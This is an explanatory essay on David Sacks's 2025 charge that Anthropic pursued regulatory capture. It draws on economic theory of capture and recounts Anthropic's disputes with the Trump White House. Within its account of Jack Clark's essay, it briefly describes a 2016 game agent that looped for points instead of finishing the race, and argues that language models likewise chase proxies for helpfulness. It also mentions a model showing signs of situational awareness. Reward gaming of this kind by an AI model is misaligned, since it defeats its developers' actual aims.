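# The Trump administration's 2025 accusation that Anthropic sought regulatory capture

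## What is regulatory capture, and what would count as proof of it?

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on artificial intelligence, accused the AI company Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was the main cause of a rush of state AI regulation that was harming startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In economics and political science, regulatory capture means that a regulated industry or firm bends regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

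Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Its leaders have long warned that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Dario Amodei, one of the founders, is its chief executive. Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, another founder, who spoke for the company on policy.

Sacks is a venture capitalist who co-founded Craft Ventures. His title, "AI and crypto czar", was an informal name for a coordinating adviser. He served as a special government employee. Federal law lets the government employ such people for up to 130 days a year and lets them keep outside business interests, subject to conflict-of-interest rules. He worked alongside Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, who came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI startups.

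### Why a company might want regulation

Companies usually lobby against rules on themselves, but in 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of why they might want regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation*, he argued that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. The state can coerce, which no firm can do alone, and Stigler listed four things an industry might want from that power: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and price-fixing.

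Control over entry is the one that matters here. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, so an industry keeps the gains only if it can keep newcomers out. Stigler's best-known example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly the main American routes. When he wrote, it had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938.

Stigler also studied a rule that looked like an ordinary public safety measure. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, and the railroads, which were losing freight to trucks, had helped make some of the rules. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits for four-wheel trucks where farmers owned more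 trucks, where rail hauls were longer (so that trucks threatened the railroads less), and where the roads were better. Those three variables explained about half of the variation. So the limits reflected the railroads' interests, but also the farmers' interests and the condition of the roads.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now treat it as the founding text. People who cite the article against big companies tend to leave out Stigler's view that small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest got 3.8 percent. On this view, one should expect the political process to produce laws that are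 more lenient toward small companies, no matter who asked for them.

Twelve years later, in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained how a firm can gain from a burden that falls on its competitors. Predatory pricing, the better-known way to hurt a rival, requires a firm to lose money now in the hope of profits later. Raising a rival's costs is profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in business. They noted that a mandatory product standard may shut rivals out at almost no cost to the firm that backs it.

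Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm sells whatever the fringe leaves over:

x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Here x is the dominant firm's output, D is total demand at price p, S is what the fringe supplies, and a is the cost-raising strategy. When a increases, the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) rises, so the fringe supplies less and the price rises. The strategy is profitable if, at the dominant firm's original output, it raises the price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Differentiating the equation shows that the price rise equals the rise in the fringe's marginal cost times S′/(S′ − D′), where S′ and D′ are the slopes of fringe supply and of demand. D′ is negative, so the multiplier is below one, and it falls towards zero as customers become more sensitive to price.

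A firm can burden itself and still come out ahead, so the fact that Anthropic would have to obey the laws it supports doesn't settle whether it sought regulatory capture. The kind of cost involved, however, weakens the accusation. Writing a safety plan costs roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it is mostly a fixed cost. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* observes that the traditional models dealt with variable costs. A fixed cost doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so it helps the dominant firm mainly if it is heavy enough to drive small firms out or keep new ones from starting. How heavy it is, and whether small firms have to pay it at all, are empirical questions.

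### Bootleggers and Baptists

Neither model does much to account for people who sincerely want a rule for moral reasons. Bruce Yandle added them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had gone into government expecting to teach regulators about costs. He was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing expensive rules. He illustrated this with the law that closes bars on Sundays. Baptists support it because they think drinking on Sunday is wrong, while bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day.

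Sixteen years later, Yandle sharpened the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, arguing that lasting social regulation needs both groups because neither moral argument nor money alone moves legislators. He added that Baptists care about the principle of a law, while bootleggers care about the details. Bootleggers want legal sales banned on Sunday but don't want Sunday drinking banned. His main example was the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those burning clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed this, as did producers of dirty eastern coal, who would otherwise have lost business to cleaner western coal. Yandle's signs of a bootlegger at work included stricter requirements for new firms than for existing ones, and grandfather clauses, which exempt firms already in the market.

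Sacks was in effect accusing Anthropic of being a bootlegger in Baptist clothes, meaning a business that makes the moral case for a rule it would profit from. Yandle described this variation in the politics of climate change. The theory is useful for directing investigators to a bill's thresholds and exemptions, but it is much weaker as evidence of guilt. Yandle thought such coalitions were everywhere. If he was right, finding one is little evidence that a particular rule is bad, since the moral case for it may still be sound.

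### Three meanings of one word

People use "regulatory capture" to mean at least three different things. In the oldest sense, an existing agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Scholars often quote an 1892 letter by Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. He advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had created would eventually come to share the railroads' views.

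Regulatory capture can also mean a company lobbying for a new rule that favours it, as the railroads did with truck weights. This is the usual meaning in arguments about AI. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that most commentators on AI use the term to mean established firms backing strict rules, such as licensing, to block new entrants.

In its loosest sense, regulatory capture covers any rule that happens to burden small firms more than large ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to exit. Peltzman's point was that rules that do good on balance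 can still have this side effect, even if nobody planned it.

When Sacks accused Anthropic in October of a regulatory capture strategy, he was describing a campaign for new rules, and his accusation should be judged in that sense. He can't have meant control of an agency, because Congress had created no AI regulator for Anthropic to take over. The dispute concerned state bills and one California law, SB 53, which the governor had signed two weeks before the accusation and which would not take effect until January 2026.

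Writers can easily shift between these meanings, though. In September 2026, after Sacks had left his post and repeated the charge, Erick Erickson published a column in Townhall that, by his own account, Anthropic's Claude had mostly written. The column opens with the definition of capture as taking over the enforcers, then turns to audits as a fixed cost that startups can't bear and to a federal approval process that Congress hadn't created.

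These senses can reasonably be connected. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that a central AI regulator would invite capture, which need not involve corruption. It counted AI companies among the likely sources of pressure, along with professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine. If that's right, a company that asks for a powerful regulator may be asking for something it can later influence. This is a prediction about an agency that doesn't exist, and it applies only to companies that ask for such an agency.

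### The standard of proof

Stigler had a simple method for finding out what a regulation was for: see who gains from it, and infer that the gain was the purpose. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this method has done a lot of damage. Every rule makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them, and will then "discover" capture in every case. They set a higher bar. On their definition, capture has occurred when the intent and action of an industry have consistently or repeatedly directed regulation away from the public interest and towards that industry's own. An argument that this has happened should do three things:

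- give a model of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, so that others can dispute it;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted with that aim, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

A benefit to the industry doesn't prove capture, since it could be a coincidence, the result of a mistake, or a by-product of a rule that serves the public. Motive doesn't prove it either. Carpenter and Moss compare motive to a quarrel that neighbours overheard between a murder victim and his son a few days before the killing. The police should talk to the son, but no court should convict him on the quarrel alone. Olney's letter also fails this standard, because it records what one interested lawyer expected of the commission, not how the commission behaved. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil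 Aeronautics Board the closest thing to a proven case, but even there the evidence that the industry caused the outcome falls somewhat short.

Carpenter and Moss's test may be too lenient, because companies seldom write down that they mean to harm the public, and much lobbying happens in private. They concede that it may miss real cases, but argue that false alarms are currently the more common error. That seems true of public argument about AI. Still, failing to prove capture by this test doesn't show that there was none.

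Their test also needs some adjusting, because Sacks accused Anthropic of a strategy, and a strategy can exist without succeeding. A fair test would be whether the rules Anthropic sought would have moved policy away from the public interest, and whether Anthropic sought them for that reason. The public interest is harder to define here than in most cases. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes Congress has passed, so that capture means a departure from a statute's purpose. That doesn't work when the dispute is over which statutes to pass. The alternative is to weigh the harm a rule might prevent against its burden on developers and users, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will weigh these differently.

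Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests have reduced the benefit of a regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace it entirely. A finding of weak capture is a reason to repair a law. Capture can also work by removing rules, which they call corrosive capture. One of their examples is preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators declared that state mortgage laws didn't apply to the banks they supervised. The Trump administration wanted to preempt state AI laws, so the same test applies to the companies and investors who supported that policy. But Carpenter and Moss say that deregulation through elected bodies is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency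 on its own.

### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose models. Most did not think industry had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence it had. The majority feared that capture would lead to rules that were too weak, or no rules at all, which is nearly the reverse of Sacks's worry. The study can't establish whether Anthropic was an exception, because the sample is small and excludes people in the industry, and the interviews took place well before SB 53.

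The paper is more useful for its account of methods. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems policymakers pay attention to; 13 named direct advocacy, and 10 named influence over academics. Sacks's charge of "fear-mongering" is an accusation of agenda-setting, so it at least describes a method of capture that experts take seriously. Wei and colleagues also warn that it can be premature to talk of capture while a debate is still going on. They question the sincerity of some corporate accusers whose own interests the charge appears to serve, and their examples include statements by Andreessen Horowitz.

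*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) defines 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. One of the two most common kinds was "narrative capture", mainly the claim that regulation stifles innovation. This again points towards capture by weakening rules. But counting news items that fit a pattern falls well short of the Carpenter and Moss standard, because it doesn't establish that policy changed or that the companies caused the change. Also, none of the four events was about an American state law.

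*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who rush to protect the public from AI may expose it to regulatory capture instead. Its reasons are plausible. The technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know less than those companies turn to them for expertise. The article cites a very broad definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, under which capture is the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. That would include nearly all successful lobbying. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI issues at least once in 2025, and that most of them represented corporate interests. Dal Bó's broad definition would cover every one of them who succeeded, so meeting it wouldn't distinguish Anthropic from other successful lobbyists.

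The definitions also differ on whether an honest mistake can count as capture. Wei and colleagues require a bad outcome that results from industry influence, and say nothing about intent. If Anthropic sincerely overestimated the danger and talked legislators into a harmful law, that would be capture under their definition but not under Carpenter and Moss's, which requires the industry to knowingly push policy away from the public interest. Sacks used the words "strategy" and "fear-mongering", which commit him to the stricter definition.

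### Four claims that evidence can test

Sacks's accusation rests on four factual claims. Some of them could be true and the others false.

He claimed that Anthropic caused the state bills. Testing this requires estimating what legislatures would have done without the company. The relevant evidence includes who drafted the bills, when Anthropic took a position, and who else was pushing for them. Endorsing a finished bill is a much smaller contribution than starting one. Even if a company did cause the bills, that would not be regulatory capture if they did more good than harm.

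He claimed that the resulting rules hurt startups. Whether they do depends on the details of each law, as Yandle would expect. State AI bills vary widely in whom they cover, and some apply only to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Such a law puts no direct duty on a small startup, though it may still raise costs for Anthropic's large rivals or for a startup that hopes to grow into one. A law that covers every business using AI would also apply to small startups that use it, but Anthropic is responsible for that law's effects only if it supported the law.

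The third claim is that Anthropic wanted a permission system, in which a company may release a model or sell a chip only after a government body approves. That veto gives officials the power over entry that Stigler thought every industry would seek. Waiting for approval costs money even when the answer is yes, and a company with one product and little cash is least able to afford it. Under a transparency law, the developer decides when to release a model, but it must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, and it faces penalties if it doesn't. Such a law gives an incumbent far less help in keeping competitors out. Some rules fall in between. A compulsory outside audit works like a permission system if the developer must pass it before release, and like a transparency law if the developer need only publish the result.

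The last claim is that Anthropic's leaders exaggerated the danger of AI, or timed their warnings about it, to get rules that would help the business. This claim is about intent and is the hardest of the four to assess. Showing that the warnings were good for business wouldn't prove it, since people can sincerely believe things that also benefit them. Better evidence would be whether the leaders said the same things before they had a company to protect, and whether they kept saying them when doing so lost the company money or political favour.

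## Why were Anthropic and the White House already at odds?

Eight months before Sacks accused Anthropic, Vice President JD Vance raised much the same suspicion in front of foreign leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said that those demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often companies that already had an advantage in the market. When "a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations", he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He named no company, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

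Anthropic wasn't an obvious target for Vance, since it was about four years old and the phrase "massive incumbent" fits its competitor Google much better. He also went straight on to mock image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man, which had been an embarrassment for Google. In the rest of the speech he argued more generally that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit incumbents, complained about what EU privacy law costs smaller firms, and promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech and all other developers". After that, any AI company that asked for safety rules could expect the administration to wonder what it stood to gain.

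Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that Trump revoked the executive order at the centre of President Biden's AI policy on the first day of his second term. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The order had told AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Several people who had made Biden's policy were now looking for jobs.

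### The Biden hires

In early 2025 Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the government's AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council. Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House adviser on AI, became an adviser to the company.

Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2025), reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that officials at a White House meeting had complained about Anthropic's lobbying and its hiring of former Biden staff, including Kelly and Chhabra. His source was one unnamed person. The Information, citing two unnamed sources, similarly reported that the hires had aggravated people working on AI in the administration. Around the time of Albergotti's story, speakers on All-In, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, attacked Anthropic for hiring Biden's AI policy staff. Sacks himself publicly made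 the complaint in October 2025, and again in a post on X on 1 March 2026.

The 2026 post helps explain why a few appointments caused so much suspicion. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group that reported the post approvingly, tied it to a December 2024 interview with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen said that under Biden's policy AI startups were "not going to be allowed to exist", and that the government planned to confine the technology to a handful of large companies under its control. Sacks argued that the officials behind this plan now worked for Anthropic. If Andreessen was right, the company had hired people who had already tried to close the market to newcomers, which is close to what Stigler meant by control over entry. But this claim depends on Andreessen's account of private warnings to his team, and his firm invests in the startups he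 was defending. Officials also commonly join the industry they know when their party loses power. Krishnan had moved the other way, from Andreessen's firm to the Trump White House.

Anthropic also employed people who had worked for Republicans. Albergotti named two, the legislative analyst Benjamin Merkel and the lobbyist Mary Croghan, although the Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, counted Merkel among the former Biden advisers. Neither ran the policy team. In June 2025, after months of searching, Anthropic came close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job, The Information reported. The hire might have shown the administration that Anthropic was trying to get along with it, but the company called it off and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. Clark said the company was bringing in someone else to be its main contact in Washington and report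 to Heck, but he wouldn't say which party that person belonged to.

### Chips for the Gulf

Buchanan's appointment also mattered because he was one of the main architects of the "AI diffusion rule", a Biden-era regulation that limited exports of advanced AI chips, including to Gulf states that wanted to build large data centres. In May 2025 the Trump administration reversed this policy and agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of these chips. Officials argued that this would draw the Gulf states closer to the United States and crowd China out of the region. It would also bring in investment and make up for some of the sales that American chipmakers had lost in China.

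Albergotti's source said that Buchanan had opposed the deal. Buchanan was an adviser defending his own earlier work, so the claim doesn't establish that Anthropic had lobbied against the deal.

Clark's public comments were milder. At a Semafor event that month, he said he could see the case for a worldwide AI platform built on American chips. But if AI became as powerful as the heads of the AI companies predicted, he said, the data centres would be like factories able to make both cars and tanks, and the United States would have to look very closely at security in countries that hadn't previously been close to it. His reservation was about how to carry out the policy, but officials who had just negotiated the deal could still take it as opposition, particularly because Anthropic employed Buchanan.

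### The budget bill

The larger quarrel that month was over a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which House Republicans had put into the budget bill that Trump called "big" and "beautiful". The White House supported the ban because it didn't want companies to face different rules in each of the 50 states, as Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) explains.

Albergotti's story of 30 May made the conflict public. Two people told him that Anthropic had been lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill, and he reported that this and the Gulf dispute had angered White House staff, who had come to see the company as an obstacle. Anthropic declined to comment. The bill also contained most of Trump's legislative programme, so lobbying against all of it would be an attack on the president's main project rather than an attempt to remove one clause, which every industry does. Amodei publicly argued only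 against the moratorium clause. In June he published a New York Times op-ed that called it "too blunt", according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* and Kantrowitz's *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

Anthropic explained its reasoning more fully in July. It said it shared the administration's worry about an inconsistent patchwork of state laws and would prefer a single national standard, but it opposed stopping the states from acting if the federal government didn't. This position is coherent, but someone who suspected regulatory capture could still reply that the threat of state laws would push Congress into passing the national standard Anthropic wanted. Whether that would be bad depends on what the standard required, and Anthropic was asking for large developers to report publicly on their safety testing.

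Albergotti thought the lobbying probably wouldn't make much difference, since the moratorium already faced major obstacles in Congress and the courts. He thought Anthropic would have done better trying to influence Trump's executive orders from the inside, as other technology companies were doing. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, a margin too wide for one company's lobbying alone to explain.

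In May, staff also objected to Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Vance had said in Paris that too many AI leaders who talked about replacing workers "miss the point", so Amodei was contradicting the vice president on a subject that voters care about. In June, after Barack Obama shared a news article reporting Amodei's forecast, Sacks wrote on X that this was part of an "influence operation" in favour of global AI governance, organised by billionaires from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members often worry about AI risk. Speakers on All-In also said that Anthropic's warnings coincided with its fundraising and described them as a smart business strategy. The charge that Anthropic spread fear for profit was therefore circulating by early June, four months before Clark's essay set off the October exchange.

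### A friendlier July

On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, and Anthropic responded the same day, mostly with praise. It welcomed faster permits for data centres and power plants. In March it had argued that American developers might have to move abroad if the country ran short of electricity. It also supported the plan's proposals for federal agencies to use AI more widely, including in defence, and for research into how AI models work internally and how to control them. It praised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for national security risks. Kelly had once led the institute. The administration had renamed it in June, dropping the word "safety", but had kept it going.

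Anthropic's two main criticisms were that the plan should do more on transparency and that the administration should not have recently decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China. Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, made chips with more raw computing power, but Anthropic argued that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory). The newest AI models improve when they can do more computation while answering a question, and bandwidth limits how much they can do. Huawei was also struggling to produce enough chips of any kind, so Anthropic concluded that the sales would fill a gap that China couldn't fill by itself.

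Anthropic publicly supported export controls on chips to China. Kantrowitz notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly rebuked Amodei for this. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the controls, because a shortage of chips holds back its Chinese competitors. But the burden would fall on Nvidia and its Chinese customers, and not directly on the American startups that Sacks later said Anthropic was harming.

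The government was also becoming a more important customer. In July the Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, with an initial award of $2 million. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* reports that Claude was already running in classified settings through partners such as the software company Palantir. Anthropic later offered Claude to federal agencies for $1. Also in July, Amodei attended an energy summit in Pennsylvania with Trump and met him there, by his own account in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). These dealings suggest that neither side had broken off relations.

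### The "feudal warlord" remark

The Pentagon contract drew attention to what Amodei had written about Trump years earlier. The Daily Wire's *DOD Awards Massive AI Contract* quoted Facebook posts in which he called Trump a "clown" who appointed "idiots", and said that a "feudal warlord lens" explained a lot about how Trump operated. It added that Amodei had given $37,800 to Biden, $20,700 to Hillary Clinton and $47,750 to the Democratic National Committee.

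Accounts differ on when Amodei made the warlord remark. TechRepublic, citing a Wall Street Journal profile of 18 September 2025, places it before the 2024 election. Fudzilla, retelling the same profile, says it came from a Facebook post urging people to vote for Kamala Harris, and Sacks also dated it to the 2024 campaign. The Daily Wire, which quotes the passage at the greatest length, puts it directly after extracts from a 2018 post. In the passage, Amodei uses the present tense to describe how Trump "sees the Attorney General" and the White House Counsel. Trump had no attorney general in 2024, so 2018 seems more likely, although Amodei may have used the comparison twice. Either way, he wrote it on Facebook before Trump's second term, and the quoted passage is about the rule of law, not AI.

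Amodei endorsed Harris in 2024, in a post that said he wasn't speaking for Anthropic and would look for areas of agreement whoever won. More recently, according to Fudzilla's account of the profile, he dropped the law firm Skadden Arps after it reached a settlement with Trump, saying that Anthropic wouldn't work with firms that gave in to an assault on the rule of law. This was arguably more pointed than the endorsement, since it was a political decision about Anthropic's business that he made as chief executive.

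### Surveillance and the September dispute

In early September, Trump hosted a dinner for technology leaders, including the heads of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic confirmed that Amodei hadn't been invited, according to a CNBC article reposted as *As Anthropic tries to maintain up with OpenAI*. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* lists his absence among the signs of tension and describes him as having stayed away from White House events, but the White House may have excluded him.

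Two weeks later, on 17 September, Albergotti's second exclusive, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (2025), reported a different complaint. Two senior officials said that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement. Its usage policy prohibits domestic surveillance, which limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with Claude. The contractors couldn't always switch to another supplier, because in some cases Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work.

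The officials, who spoke anonymously, suspected that Anthropic enforced its rules selectively, according to its politics, and kept the wording vague so that it could interpret the rules broadly. One said the company was passing moral judgement on how police agencies do their jobs. Anthropic again declined to comment.

The complaint about vagueness has some support. Anthropic's policy didn't define domestic surveillance in a law-enforcement context, while OpenAI's prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that monitoring with legal authority is acceptable. The evidence for political bias is much weaker. Albergotti wrote that the policy had long been in effect, and he cited no case in which Anthropic had allowed one agency a use it refused another, or had been more generous under Biden. A vague rule makes selective enforcement possible, but showing that it happened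 would require at least one such case.

### Policy, loyalty and terms of use

In October Sacks listed most of these grievances in one post. He denied targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had approved Claude for use across the government, Fortune (2025) reported. He said the company had chosen to present itself as a "foe of the Trump administration", according to CryptoRank. As proof, he cited the op-eds against the moratorium and the administration's chip policy, along with three things that were not about regulation: the warlord remark, the Harris endorsement and the Biden hires.

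They are also the only item on his list that bears directly on regulatory capture. By opposing the moratorium, Anthropic helped keep state rules possible. A company that wanted rules to protect it from competitors would have done the same, as would a company that sincerely thought some rules were necessary. The content of the laws Anthropic went on to support distinguishes the two motives.

The hires, the endorsement and the Facebook posts concern party loyalty. Albergotti wrote in September that the White House had championed American AI companies and expected something in return. Amodei came to believe that this expectation explained nearly all of the conflict. In a memo to staff that leaked in 2026, he wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because "we haven't donated to Trump" and hadn't offered "dictator-style praise". Futurism, which quotes the memo, adds that OpenAI's president,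 Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) also traces the conflict to the company's decision not to play by the new rules of Trump's Washington. Amodei's explanation flatters his company and leaves out real disagreements over chips and state laws. Still, a firm that hopes to shape federal rules in its favour would normally court the people who write them, and Anthropic did less of this than its rivals. Albergotti did suggest that its coolness could be shrewd, because the company might be better placed under the next president.

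The surveillance dispute was about the terms on which Anthropic would sell to the government. Anthropic lost business by refusing the work and put no burden on competitors, so the refusal doesn't support the accusation of regulatory capture. But this dispute did the most lasting damage of the three, because a similar refusal to allow the Pentagon "all lawful use" of Claude led to the supply-chain risk designation of 2026.

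## What did each side say in October 2025?

The exchange began with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), an essay that Clark first gave as a talk at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and then published in Import AI, his weekly newsletter. Axios dates the essay to Monday 13 October. It opens with his childhood memory of mistaking shapes in his dark bedroom for creatures, then turning on the light and seeing only clothes on a chair. With AI, he wrote, people turn on the light and find that the creatures are real. He called the technology "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

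He also accused unnamed people of spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool. A day later, Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening the public for gain.

### Clark's evidence and what he asked for

Some of Clark's evidence came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's newest model, released in September. Its system card, the document a developer publishes to describe a new model's tests and behaviour, recorded a jump in signs of "situational awareness". Clark wrote that the model sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. He compared this to a hammer coming off a factory line and remarking that it is a hammer.

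He also said that AI was starting to help build AI. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were speeding up the labs' own developers, and models were writing "non-trivial chunks of code" for the tools that would train later models. Clark said this was not yet self-improving AI. But he said AI had been useless for AI development a few years earlier, and he asked where it would be in another year or two.

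An older example explains why this frightened Clark. In December 2016, when he and Amodei were both at OpenAI, they wrote about an agent they had trained to play a boat-racing video game. The agent learned to keep scoring by circling through the same high-value barrel, so it never finished the race, and it crashed and caught fire on every lap. Clark thought a language model rewarded for seeming helpful has the same problem. Its developers can reward only a rough stand-in for what they want, and the model learns to pursue the stand-in.

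These facts are fairly modest, and anyone could look up the system card, but Clark's conclusions went further. In a preamble he said his argument didn't depend on whether AI systems are truly self-aware, because behaviour that nobody can fully explain or predict is scary either way. Yet he later argued that the system now starting to design its successor is "increasingly self-aware" and will therefore "surely" come to think for itself about how it wants to be designed. That step depends on self-awareness, or something very like it, and he gave no support for "surely". He then conceded that no system does this today. A reader looking for fear-mongering could point to this argument.

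His requests were much milder than his imagery. He wanted people in AI to spend less time pressing their own scenarios on the public and more time listening, including to labour groups and religious leaders. He also wanted the public to make AI companies disclose more. People anxious about jobs should "force us to share economic data", he wrote. Those worried about mental health or children should force the companies to monitor their platforms for harm and share what they found, and those worried about misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend) should force them to publish details about it. He didn't ask for licences, approval before release or a new agency, and he didn't mention SB 53 or any other bill.

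One passage in Clark's essay does help Sacks's case. Clark predicted that "there will surely be some crisis", and said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". He wanted people in AI to tell far more of the public what worried them and to have policy ideas ready when the crisis came. This is agenda-setting, which the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named more often than any other method of influence. Clark said he wanted only a transparency regime in place before the crisis. But he did not say what the more ambitious things might be, so the essay is weak evidence about what Anthropic would support later.

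Later in the same newsletter, Clark discussed AI-designed proteins that slip past the safety screening of companies that make DNA to order. He predicted that some entity would have to deliberately build and control the "biggest AI model in the world" and use it to check DNA orders. That sounds much more like a closed market, but he was guessing about biosecurity, and he didn't say who the entity would be or propose a law to create it.

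### Sacks's post of 14 October

Sacks replied the next day, and Pietsch had published the story by 1:15 p.m. Washington time. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that Sacks used his personal X account, so the post wasn't formally a White House statement, though few readers would have made that distinction.

Sacks attached a two-sentence post to Clark's own. He first wrote, "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He treated Clark's essay as proof, but it could show only that Clark tried to alarm people, and Sacks gave no evidence of what Clark hoped to gain. He then wrote that the company "is principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark didn't discuss state legislation in the essay, so it has no bearing on this claim, and Sacks named no bill or startup.

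Several people who follow AI closely answered that Clark obviously meant what he had written. *AI #138 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, collects their posts alongside a long, angry attack on Sacks. They include Roon, a pseudonymous poster at Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies AI risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that nobody would publish something that sounds so strange to ordinary people without believing it. This is a reasonable objection to the word "sophisticated", since a calculating lobbyist would probably have written something duller. But it doesn't address the claim about state laws, and posts chosen by a blogger hostile to Sacks aren't a fair sample of opinion.

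Reed Albergotti of Semafor, who had broken both earlier stories about White House anger at the company, was less partial. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He thought the two sides really disagreed about the technology. Sacks, as he described it, believed that predictions of AI destroying humanity or replacing most workers had turned out wrong, and that models were improving gradually in a competitive market. Clark thought it was too early to conclude this, because AI might learn to improve itself and then advance much faster. This disagreement helps explain the accusation. If Sacks was sure the danger was imaginary, he would naturally look for another reason why a well-informed company kept warning about it, and commercial advantage was the obvious one.

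### Clark's replies

Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and had "a slightly different view" in some others. He said the company expressed those views in a "substantive, fact-forward way" and that he found it "very bizarre" that others weren't doing the same.

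"Slightly" was generous, given the company's public opposition to the state-law moratorium and to chip sales to China.

Clark also said that Anthropic had supported SB 53 only because federal lawmakers had made no progress, and that he would prefer one national standard. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

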